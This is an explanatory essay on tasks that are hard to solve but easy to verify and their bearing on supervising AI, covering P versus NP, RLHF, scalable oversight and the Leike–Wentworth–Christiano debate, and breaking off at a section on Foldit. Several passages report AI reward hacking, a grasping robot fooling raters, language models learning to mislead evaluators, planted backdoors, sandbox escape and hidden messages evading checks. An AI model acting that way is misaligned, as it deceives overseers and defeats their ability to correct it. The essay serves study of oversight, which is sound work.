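# Tasks That Are Hard to Solve but Easy to Verify, and Their Use in Overseeing AI

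## What does it mean for a task to be hard to solve but easy to verify?

Some tasks take a lot of work to solve, but anyone can check a finished answer quickly. A sudoku may take someone an hour, while a friend can check the completed grid in a minute or two by reading along the rows, columns and boxes. The difference in effort or ability between solving a task and verifying an answer to it is called the generation-verification gap. Computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly through the question of P versus NP (roughly, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check). Crowdsourcing projects such as Foldit, an online game in which volunteers fold proteins, rely on it. AI safety researchers care about it because AI systems already do some work better than the people who supervise them. If checking is generally easier than doing, those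 people may still be able to tell good work from bad.

### The basic terms

Solving a task, also called generation, means producing an answer, design, proof or program that meets some requirement. Verifying, or checking, means deciding whether a particular answer meets that requirement. The verifier is whoever or whatever accepts, rejects or scores the answer, such as a teacher or a program that runs tests. A solver can often make verifying easier by supplying a certificate, which is extra information that lets the verifier confirm the answer quickly. For example, if a solver claims that a maze has a way out, a line drawn from entrance to exit is a certificate, because the verifier can follow it instead of searching for a route.

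A verifier is sound if it accepts no wrong answers and complete if it rejects no right ones. Neither property is much use alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting every answer or complete by accepting every answer. Theorists usually require soundness even against a solver who is trying to deceive the verifier. In daily life, people tend to settle for the much weaker standard of catching honest mistakes.

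One can test a verifier by comparing its verdicts with a gold standard, which is a trusted record or measurement of the correct answer. Gold standards often take a lot of time or money to obtain, so people fall back on proxy scores, which are easy to compute and stand in for the quality that matters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants a result that would still please after a few hours of close inspection. Nobody has a few hours for every training run, so the designers might instead check whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on that proxy. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means gaining a high score by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the intended task.

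### An example with numbers

In the subset-sum problem, a solver is given a set of large whole numbers and must find a subset that adds up exactly to a target, or establish that there isn't one. With twenty numbers, there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible subsets, because each number is either in or out. A solver who tries them one by one may have to go through them all, which would take a person about four months at one subset every ten seconds, day and night. To check a proposed subset, a verifier only has to add up its members, which takes at most 19 additions, and compare the total with the target. Barring slips in arithmetic, this check is sound (it accepts only correct subsets) and complete (it accepts every correct subset).

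The gap also widens quickly as the list grows. Each new number doubles the possible subsets but gives the verifier at most one more addition to do. With forty numbers, there are about 1.1 trillion subsets, but the verifier needs at most 39 additions to check a proposed one.

The crudest method requires those million sums, but a faster one has been known since 1974, when Ellis Horowitz and Sartaj Sahni published what is now called meet-in-the-middle. The solver splits the twenty numbers into two groups of ten, lists the 1,024 possible sums of each group, sorts both lists, and goes through them together looking for a pair that adds up to the target. That replaces about a million sums with about two thousand. For n numbers, the method reduces the number of steps from roughly 2^n to roughly 2^(n/2). Whether any method could be exponentially faster on the hardest cases was a longstanding open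 question, according to *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (2026). OpenAI brought the figure down to 2^(0.49n) in a preprint of October 4, 2026, which *Subset Sum in Almost-Linear Time* (2026) cites. For a hundred numbers, ignoring smaller factors, that means about 2^49 steps instead of 2^50. The solver still needs hundreds of trillions of steps, while the verifier needs 99 additions. But people usually measure the gap between solving and verifying using the best solving method found so far, so the gap can shrink when someone finds a better one.

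It is also easier to verify that a suitable subset exists than to verify that none does. Showing such a subset proves the first claim, but there is nothing comparable to show for the second, so a verifier who is told only that no subset works may have to repeat much of the search.

### Cheaper, equal, dearer

Subset sum is much easier to verify than to solve, but some tasks are not. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares the effort of solving and verifying a range of tasks and finds that either can be harder. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to verify, because the solver has to try many candidates while the verifier only has to confirm that the constraints hold. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much effort as checking the sum, because the obvious way to check it is to do the addition again. Understanding someone else's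 data-processing script can also take as long as writing one's own. Other tasks are harder to verify than to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay may take longer than writing it did, and anyone can propose a diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

The same product can be easy or very hard to verify, depending on the requirement. Wei observes that building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers many years, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can confirm that the photographs load, but can't tell from using the site whether it stores passwords safely. *Oversight*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, explains that an attacker needs to find only one hole, whereas the person verifying has to rule out all of them.

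Preparation can also make a task easier to verify. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with an answer key, and a good set of test cases spares a programming teacher from reading each student's code line by line. Both take work to prepare but can be reused for every later check. Sometimes preparation helps only partly. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones will settle many answers, but an unfamiliar name still needs looking up. Wei is mainly interested in training, and the essay's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI on it.

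### Easier, easy and reliable

Discussions of the gap between solving and verifying tend to conflate three claims. The first is that verifying is easier than solving, which can be true even when both are hard. The referees of a long mathematical proof do less work than its author did, but may still need months. The second is that verifying is easy, meaning that the verifier can finish the job with the time, money and skill available. The third is that verifying is reliable, meaning that the verifier is sound and complete enough for the purpose, however much work verifying takes.

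A check can be easy but unreliable. A verifier of the 900-digit sum could recompute only the last fifty digits. This takes about an eighteenth of the work, and it is both easy in itself and easier than solving. The check is complete, because it never rejects a correct sum, but badly unsound, because it accepts any sum whose errors all lie further to the left. A large trial of the bison diet is fairly reliable if well run, but it is neither easy nor easier than thinking up the diet.

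Verifying a task can be "easier" than solving it in several senses. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggest that one could compare the labour, effort or number of insights required, or use a formal measure from complexity theory. For supervising AI, the most important measure is probably the ability required. Checking a proof in an advanced field takes less time than finding it, but it may require much of the same training, and the time saved doesn't help a supervisor who has none of that training.

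Leike and colleagues also point to yes-or-no questions as an exception. Judging an answer to one takes the same work as producing it, because both require deciding which answer is right. They argue that evaluation becomes easier than production again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. The explanation then serves as a certificate, provided it supports the answer.

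### How human judgments train a model

These distinctions matter to AI developers because human judgment is one of the main materials from which they build their systems. Some goals are hard to write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and instead of defining a good backflip they showed a person pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a second program, now usually called a reward model, to predict the person's choices. It gives each clip a score, and the scores translate into a prediction like this:

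probability that the person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either. If A leads by one point, it predicts that the person will choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if A leads by three points, about 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. An algorithm then trains the robot's controller through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, by repeatedly adjusting the controller to raise its score. The reward model provides the score, so the person does not have to watch every attempt.

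OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Teaching a simulated robot to do one took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of practice. When the researchers instead spent two hours writing a formula for backflips by hand, the resulting flip was clumsier.

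Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3. A team of about 40 contractors first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's outputs for the same request. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it. They also penalised the language model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, because a model trained hard enough on an imperfect score will exploit the imperfections. Raters preferred the outputs of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. Developers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

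The rater's judgment is an inexact proxy for the actual quality of the output, and the reward model's score is an inexact proxy for the rater's judgment. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, which the researchers considered quite high for such a complex task.

If raters cannot tell good output from bad and choose at random, every comparison tends towards an even split. The formula's best-fitting scores are then all about equal, so training has no direction to follow. More likely, the raters still have preferences, perhaps for answers that are long or sound confident. The reward model will then give such answers high scores, and training will produce more of them. Nothing in the procedure reveals the problem, because the scores rise whether or not the output improves.

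OpenAI reported an early instance in 2017. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth, which solved the problem. They could find this fix because they knew what grasping looks like. The same problem is harder to see in language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training models on stand-ins for human approval increased the approval they received but barely improved their correctness. Raters working under time limits also made more mistakes in judging the output after this training. More time may not be enough to fix this, since Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human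 Feedback*, argue that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and extended time.

### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues used the phrase "scalable oversight" in 2016 to describe a problem in training AI: careful human evaluation is expensive, so developers need to make a small amount of it cover a lot of training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more raters makes evaluation less scarce, but it doesn't help if none of them understands the task.

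The second sense is now the more common one in AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), for example, describes scalable oversight as research on techniques that might let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones. Human oversight is also still scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both definitions and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces. It also finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

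Jan Leike, who has worked on the problem at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). Leike asks the listener to imagine a question with two possible answers, such as whether a statement is true, or whether a long record of an AI agent's actions includes any that harmed someone. The question has a correct answer, but the supervisors don't know it. Leike thought that developers could still pay people to answer most such questions in 2024, but that eventually they would not be able to. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike described researchers as still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced.

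Supervisors who don't know the answer also find it hard to tell how well they are supervising. Bowman and colleagues get around this by experimenting with models that outperform lay people but not experts, a setup researchers call sandwiching. The lay people supervise the model without expert help. Experts take part only at the end, when their judgment is used as the standard for measuring how well the supervision worked.

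### The argument for relying on the gap

The hope that people can supervise AI systems more able than themselves rests on an argument whose central premise is that, for many tasks, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues stated this premise as an explicit assumption in 2018. The full argument, including the steps that people usually leave out, is as follows.

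1. To supervise an AI system, people need only judge what it produces. They need not be able to produce it themselves.
2. For many of the tasks that matter, judging is easier than doing.
3. So there are tasks that AI does better than people but whose results people can still judge correctly.
4. Training AI on those judgments, or using them to decide which outputs to accept, leads to AI that does those tasks as people intended.
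5. Supervision can therefore outlast the point at which AI overtakes people at the task.

The backflip fits the pattern well because anybody can recognise one, even though nobody can demonstrate it in the body of a one-legged robot. Leike and colleagues extend the approach to tasks whose results are too complex for people to judge unaided. AI assistants trained on human judgments of simpler tasks help people evaluate the results, and the process can repeat at each new level of difficulty.

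The known difficulties affect different steps, so answering one may not answer the others. Step 1, that people need only judge the output, depends on the verifier checking everything that matters in the output. A set of tests covers the situations its author thought of, and a program can pass every test and still fail at its purpose. Step 2, that judging is easier than doing, has direct counterexamples in the diet and the search for security holes. People disagree about how typical these are. Leike thinks the principle is generally sound, and in the 2024 talk he extended it to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend.

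Step 3 does not follow from step 2 alone. Judging work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard for the people available, or unreliable when they do it. Evidence about how often human reviewers miss errors is relevant here, but where no gold standard exists, nobody can directly measure how often the judgments are wrong. Step 4 is vulnerable to reward hacking, because people may judge ordinary work quite accurately but do badly on work that training has shaped to win their approval. The extension to AI assistants is vulnerable to correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same items. If an assistant overlooks the same flaws as the system it is helping to check, their agreement is weak evidence that the work is correct.

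Alignment research done by AI faces most of these difficulties at once. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, warned in May 2026 that such research would contain systematic errors that nobody detects. One reason, which concerns step 4, is that optimisation concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. The Institute also expects AI agents to make mistakes unlike human ones and to offer solutions based on arguments people cannot evaluate, either of which would undermine step 3. Finally, AI systems that share weights, data and training may produce work that is more alike than that of separate human researchers, which makes it riskier to have one system check another.

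## Is verifying always easier than solving?

No, some things are much easier to make than to judge. For most tasks where people rely on judging being easier, nobody has proved that it is. This affects step 2 of the argument for supervising AI by judging its work, which holds that judging is easier than doing for many important tasks. People often defend that step by citing P versus NP. The mathematics helps explain when verifying is easy, but it applies only to tasks with a precise requirement, and much of it concerns answers that come with a certificate.

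### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists usually study yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a list of numbers has a subset that adds up to a target. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The check must be complete, so that every input whose answer is yes has at least one certificate that passes, and sound, so that no certificate passes for an input whose answer is no.

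In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of a Meta employee who has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. To check a proposed group, a verifier only has to look up its 44,850 pairs. Finding the group is much harder, because nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many to try.

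Every question in P is also in NP, because a verifier who can solve the problem quickly can do that and ignore the certificate. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P, and it was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that the answer is no, and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A fast algorithm for any one of tens of thousands of NP problems, including the search for a group of friends, would show that the answer is yes, because every problem in NP can be translated into each of them.

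Another post on the same blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), repeats a list from about two years earlier of reasons to believe that P and NP differ. One is that many people have looked for fast methods without success. Another is that a fast method for one central problem would make all of NP easy. The writer finds the second reason more compelling but still not a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Scott Aaronson reports that his confidence that P and NP differ fell from 97 to 95 percent in October 2026, when a related conjecture turned out to be false, and rose to 96 percent in November, after Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of the claim.

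Proving whether P equals NP might change little in practice. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, as Fortnow points out, or the two could differ while existing programs still work well on the cases people care about. The definitions of P and NP concern how the work grows with input length for the hardest inputs of each length, so they don't determine how much work a particular problem takes to solve.

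### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The conjecture that was disproved in October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was about how hard it is to solve 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" and has to set n variables so that every condition holds. Trying all the settings takes about 2^n steps. A cleverer method might bring that down to 2^(n/3) or 2^(n/10), but Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who introduced the hypothesis in 1999, conjectured that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero.

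OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted this with an AI-discovered algorithm. Fortnow gives OpenAI's running time in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out constants and smaller factors, it is

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no fixed c can work. The algorithm is therefore subexponential, but still far slower than polynomial, and no polynomial method for 3-SAT is known. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

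The refutation hardly changes the practical gap between solving and verifying. Stefan Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search only at some size above 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or subset sum, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

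The new algorithm does weaken evidence based on failed attempts. For 27 years people had failed to find a subexponential method for 3-SAT, and many of them took this as a sign that none existed. The case for P ≠ NP relies partly on the same kind of failure. Aaronson's drop of two percentage points seems reasonable, since the new algorithm is still far from polynomial time, but anyone who thinks a gap is permanent because nobody has closed it should probably be less sure than before.

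### Checking a matrix product

Verifying can also take less computation than solving for tasks that computers already do quickly, such as multiplying two square matrices (tables of numbers). To get each entry of the product, a solver multiplies a row of matrix A by a column of matrix B, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If the matrices have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, this schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries, or a billion in total.

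In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product C:

1. Pick a random column r of 1,000 entries, each of them 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Accept C if the columns from steps 2 and 3 are identical, and reject it otherwise.

Multiplying a table by a single column takes a million multiplications, so one run takes about 3 million. A correct product always passes.

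For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the solver claims 51 instead of 50. If r is (0, 1), step 2 gives (22, 50) and step 3 gives (22, 51), so the verifier catches the mistake. If r is (1, 0), both steps give (19, 43), because the column containing the mistake is multiplied by zero. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal the mistake.

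The same reasoning works for larger tables and for any number of mistakes. Suppose one entry of C is off by d, and every entry of r is fixed except the one that multiplies this mistake. Switching that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the discrepancy in the row by d, so at most one of the two settings makes the discrepancy zero. A single run therefore misses a wrong product at most half the time. The probability that twenty runs, each with a new random column, all miss it is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and together they take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

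This guarantee holds even against a dishonest solver, as long as the solver has to commit to C before seeing r. A solver who knew r in advance could arrange the mistakes so that they cancel out. A solver can also use fewer than the billion multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about 280 million for tables of this size, though it uses many more additions. Solving with this method still takes more work than checking, but the difference is smaller.

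### "There is a flaw" and "there is no flaw"

A program that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion. If someone claims that the program has a bug and supplies an input on which it fails, a verifier can confirm the bug by running the program once. No single input can show that the program has no bugs, and testing all of them would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second.

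A yes-or-no question belongs to the complexity class coNP if its "no" answers have short certificates. One example is "Does this program work on every input of this size?", provided that the program runs quickly and the verifier can recognise a wrong output, because one bad input proves that the answer is no. If NP and coNP were the same class, the "yes" answers would always have short certificates too. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, because if P equalled NP, then NP would equal coNP.

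Some claims that nothing of a certain kind exists do have short certificates. To show that nobody can colour a map with three colours so that neighbours always differ, it may be enough to point out four countries that all border one another. Saying that a number is prime rules out every possible divisor, yet Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. A mathematical proof about a program can likewise cover all 2^64 inputs in a few pages. But somebody has to find the proof, and for an arbitrary program there may not be a short one. (Interactive proofs, in which the verifier questions the solver over several rounds, can establish some claims for which nobody knows a short certificate.)

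### Things that are easier to make than to judge

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives an example where verifying is much harder than solving. Anyone who can program can write a program that halts, or eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. A verifier can run a program and wait, but as long as the program is still running, waiting doesn't show whether it will ever stop.

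Verifying is easier than solving for some tasks involving prime numbers, but seems harder for others. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes almost instantly. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's website, gives factoring the product as an example of easy verification, because recovering the primes is practically impossible but checking two proposed factors takes a split second. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives an example of hard verification. Making a number that is the product of exactly two primes is easy, but a verifier who receives only the number has no obvious way to confirm that it is one without factoring it.

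Hashing is a more extreme case of verifying being harder than solving. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. Anyone can hash a photograph of a dog, but a verifier given only the string can't tell whether it came from a photograph of a dog.

Another commenter objected that these examples change the meaning of "generate" from finding the solution to a given problem to finding a problem that has a given solution. The objection is fair for the halting example, where the maker can pick the easiest program but the verifier has to handle every program. If the maker picks the one-word program, verifying is trivial too. The objection is weaker for primes and hashes, because the products and strings that the maker easily produces are the same ones that the verifier can't recognise.

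These products and strings are hard to judge because the maker has thrown information away. If the maker hands over the two factors, the verifier can multiply them and test that each is prime. Given the photograph, the verifier can hash it, compare the strings and look at the dog. With this extra information, called a certificate, verifying is again easier than solving. It therefore matters whether a supervisor receives only an answer or can insist on the working. A handwritten signature is also easier to produce than to authenticate, but it has no working to hand over, which may be why people bring in witnesses.

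### Leike's case for the general rule

Jan Leike defended his version of the principle, introduced in the previous section, at length in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He begins with P versus NP but draws mostly on ordinary life. Spectators can usually tell who is winning a football match from the scoreboard, or a game of StarCraft from each player's units and economy, although very few could play at that level. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Companies can't put as much effort into evaluating employees as the employees put into their jobs, yet they still promote some people and dismiss others. Leike argues that those decisions would be essentially random if evaluation were no easier than the work. Peer reviewers can also learn something about the quality of months of research in a few hours.

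These examples show that useful judgments often take little effort. They are weaker evidence about tasks in general, because people have arranged many of the examples to be easy to judge. Leike says that any game worth watching has this property, presumably because few people would watch a game they couldn't follow. The rules of football also provide a gold standard, which most work lacks. Even in football, a spectator can read the score without being able to tell whether a substitution was wise. The argument about jobs shows that employers get some signal, but not how good it is, and a firm can survive many poor judgments if its competitors make them too.

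Leike gives several exceptions, including signatures, hashed or encrypted images, and nutritional supplements. Supplements often don't contain what their labels say, but customers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out, so low-quality products flood the market.

The exceptions that matter most for AI involve a solver who is trying to deceive the verifier, or a verifier who can't try the product out. Leike notes that someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. An evaluator who doesn't know about this trick will miss it when reading the training code. Running suspicious code is also unsafe if it might break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Leike accepts that in such a case it could be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find a hidden flaw. Verifying would then be harder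 than solving for one of the tasks that supervisors of AI would most like to do. Leike says the everyday evidence strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that verifying is easier than solving in alignment research.

### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth argued in 2022 that verifying seems easier than solving because people generalize from a biased sample of problems, those in NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so the conjecture that P and NP differ implies only that some of these problems are hard to solve, which Wentworth calls "a less impressive claim". The halting problem, for example, is outside NP. Wentworth is right about what complexity theory supports, and none of the replies refutes this.

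Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 backflip experiments, replied in the comments that most people's intuition has a different origin. They notice that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, or that they can tell whether software is useful without being able to write it. Christiano compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. In the same way, someone might submit a program that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops only when it finds one. The customer doesn't have to work out whether it halts, and can send it back and ask for a clearer program.

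This reply gives up completeness to keep soundness. The verifier will reject some good answers, but it accepts only those that are clearly good. The halting problem does not rule out such a verifier. A participant in the online discussion *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* explains that no checker can reliably sort all code into secure and insecure, but a checker could also answer that it is uncertain and that the programmer should improve the code. Whether this is practical depends on how often good solvers can meet the stricter standard. A solver can easily make a pile of sand taller, but may be unable to find any AI system whose safety is obvious.

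Wentworth answered that the real trouble comes from adversaries and from requirements that contain the words "for all". A dishonest solver looks for bad answers that seem clearly good, rather than borderline ones that the verifier would recognise as unclear and could send back. The everyday examples feel easy because people don't demand complete success. Reviewers don't have to find every error in a paper, and Wentworth suspected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Another commenter added the example of a plan that must not contain a hidden message, which isn't easy to confirm even after seeing the plan.

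Christiano pointed out that if an error in a paper meant death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. A "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough to deter fraud, and Christiano thought the same goes for delegating work to AI. Christiano granted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but if someone else finds the problem, it is usually easy to confirm. Supervisors could therefore use AI systems to look for flaws and spend their own time judging the reports. Leike describes the same approach in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where one model writes a large program and another points out possible bugs.

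Christiano then asked for an example of a vulnerability that remains hard to verify after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth thought the lack of examples was weak evidence, because people would usually fail to notice them. He mentioned juries, which may not be able to tell which lawyer has exposed a real error. Another commenter replied that juries go wrong for other reasons too, such as ignoring the official criteria. Christiano answered that one can look for cases that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and that software provides a gold standard, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by attacking the system. He had looked at some entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that lay people could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once the trick was pointed out.

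Christiano seems to have the better argument here, at least for software. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, and the verifier doesn't have to follow the attacker's reasoning. The argument is weaker where nobody can run the attack, either because it would be too dangerous or because the alleged flaw would only show up years later.

A third participant asked how any of this would show that no flaws are left. The AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. The participant wanted to reach a point where the AI reports no remaining flaws and people have reason to believe it. Confirming reported flaws one at a time can't justify that belief, because each confirmation shows only that a particular flaw exists. This is a practical example of the gap between NP and coNP.

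A good critic's failure to find a flaw can still be evidence that a program is sound. Suppose half of a thousand programs have a serious flaw, and a critic finds 90 percent of such flaws and raises no false alarms. It reports 450 of the flawed programs and passes the other 550 programs, of which 50 are flawed. A program that passes therefore has about a 9 percent chance of being flawed, down from 50 percent. A second, equally good critic whose mistakes are independent would lower this to about 1 percent, but one that misses the same flaws as the first would leave it at 9 percent. The calculation also depends on the 90 percent detection rate, which people have to measure on flaws they already know about, and a solver that hides flaws on purpose will try to hide other kinds. So the commenter is right that the loop cannot prove the absence of flaws, but it can make them less likely to the extent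 that the critics are good, varied and tested on the right kinds of flaws.

### Refrigerators and other household goods

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), using household goods as an example. Wentworth predicts that close research on a keyboard, a desk, a refrigerator or another household product would usually show it to be worse than it should be, in ways that the buyer didn't notice and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth and Christiano had earlier disagreed about how bad one type of portable air conditioner is. Wentworth expects the same problem with AI, where people who don't know what to look for will get work that is bad in ways they can't see.

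One reply was that this argument shows at most that verifying is not easy, whereas Christiano's side had said that it is easier than solving. A refrigerator may have a dozen faults that its owner never discovers, but building a better one would still be much harder for the owner than checking it. Another commenter said that they were mostly pleasantly surprised when they learned more about popular products, and that a buyer with limited time wants a purchase that improves life, even if a long investigation could have found a better one.

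The reply is correct about the logic, but it doesn't save the argument for supervising AI. Step 3 of that argument depends on people judging correctly, so evidence that buyers miss important faults weakens it even if those buyers could never have built the product. It is unclear how much, because Wentworth offers a prediction about what research on household goods would find and accepts that testing it properly would mean investigating a lot of products in depth.

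Wentworth also argued that most real problems lie outside NP, and gave the example of choosing the refrigerator that best serves one's own long-term values. Nobody can write down a formula that checks this. A commenter answered that the word "problem" had two meanings here. Choosing a refrigerator isn't a computational problem until someone specifies how to score refrigerators, and if the score were quick to compute, the problem would be in P, because the buyer could score every model and take the best. This seems right, so P and NP don't help either side much. The difficulty is in specifying what one wants, which a faster computer or a better certificate won't solve.

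Outsourced code, another of Wentworth's examples, is closer to the work people now give to AI. A contractor sends back a large program, and the customer wants to know whether it does the job and has no security holes. Formal verification tools can in principle prove both, but the customer first has to state the requirements in a formal language, which Wentworth thinks takes at least as much work as writing the program. AI may have made formal verification easier since 2024, because it can now write many of the proofs. It can also draft the formal requirements, but someone then has to check that they match what the customer wanted.

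Some readers accused Wentworth of inferring that most important properties are hard to verify from the claim that some are. Wentworth replied that for dangerous AI, one property that people cannot verify is enough if their survival depends on it. This is a better argument than the one from household goods, because it doesn't require most things to be hard to judge. It also limits Christiano's point about fraud. A fair chance of getting caught discourages fraud because the offender expects punishment and the victims usually survive. If a single undetected flaw could do irreparable damage, a fair chance of catching it is much less reassuring.

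## How did Foldit and other crowdsourcing projects verify their volunteers' work?

Foldit's scientists checked their players' work in two ways. A program scored each shape as the player moved it, and laboratories later measured the real structures of a small number of proteins. Players kept finding designs that scored well but would not fold in reality. Projects that collect labels or transcriptions have no such score, so they compare different volunteers' answers or mix in questions whose answers they already know.

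### How the game works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Predicting the shape from the chain is hard because there are so many candidates. If each of 100 amino acids could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 followed by 47 zeros. Proteins generally settle into the shape with the lowest energy, the one that best balances the attractions and repulsions between their atoms. A computer can estimate the energy of a proposed shape with far less work than it needs to find the best one. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on social research, explains that the protein-folding game Foldit is possible only because solutions are easier to check than to generate.

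David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington developed Rosetta, a program that searches for low-energy protein shapes. Volunteers ran it on their home computers, where a screensaver showed the protein folding. In Zhao and Wang's interview *Protein designer David Baker* (2020), Baker recalls getting letters from volunteers who thought the computer was doing a poor job and that they could do better. Foldit, released in 2008, let volunteers try folding proteins themselves.

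Cooper, Khatib and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game*, describe how a player works on a puzzle, which starts from a badly folded protein:

1. The game marks trouble spots, such as atoms that are too close together, empty spaces inside the protein, and water-avoiding parts that stick out when they should be buried.
2. The player changes the shape by pulling on the chain, rotating a coiled section, or attaching "rubber bands" that draw two parts together. The player can also freeze parts that already look right.
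3. The player runs automatic tools. "Shake" rearranges the side chains, "wiggle" moves the protein in small steps towards lower energy, and "rebuild" replaces a section of the chain.
4. The game recalculates the energy and updates the player's score and place on the leader board.

The score is simply the energy with its sign reversed, so that lower energy earns more points:

score = −(Rosetta energy)

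This score doesn't directly verify that a shape is the right one. A shape is right only if no other shape has lower energy, and scoring it doesn't rule out a better shape that nobody tried. Rosetta also only approximates the real energy. A wrong shape can therefore win a puzzle because nobody found the right one, or because Rosetta gives the wrong one a better score.

To find out whether a shape is right, scientists have to measure the protein, usually by X-ray crystallography or nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). These slow measurements are the gold standard for Foldit. According to Baker, even the simpler experiments that test a newly designed protein took four to six weeks in 2020, while a computer could produce hundreds of thousands of candidate designs for scientists to filter before testing.

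### Ten blind puzzles

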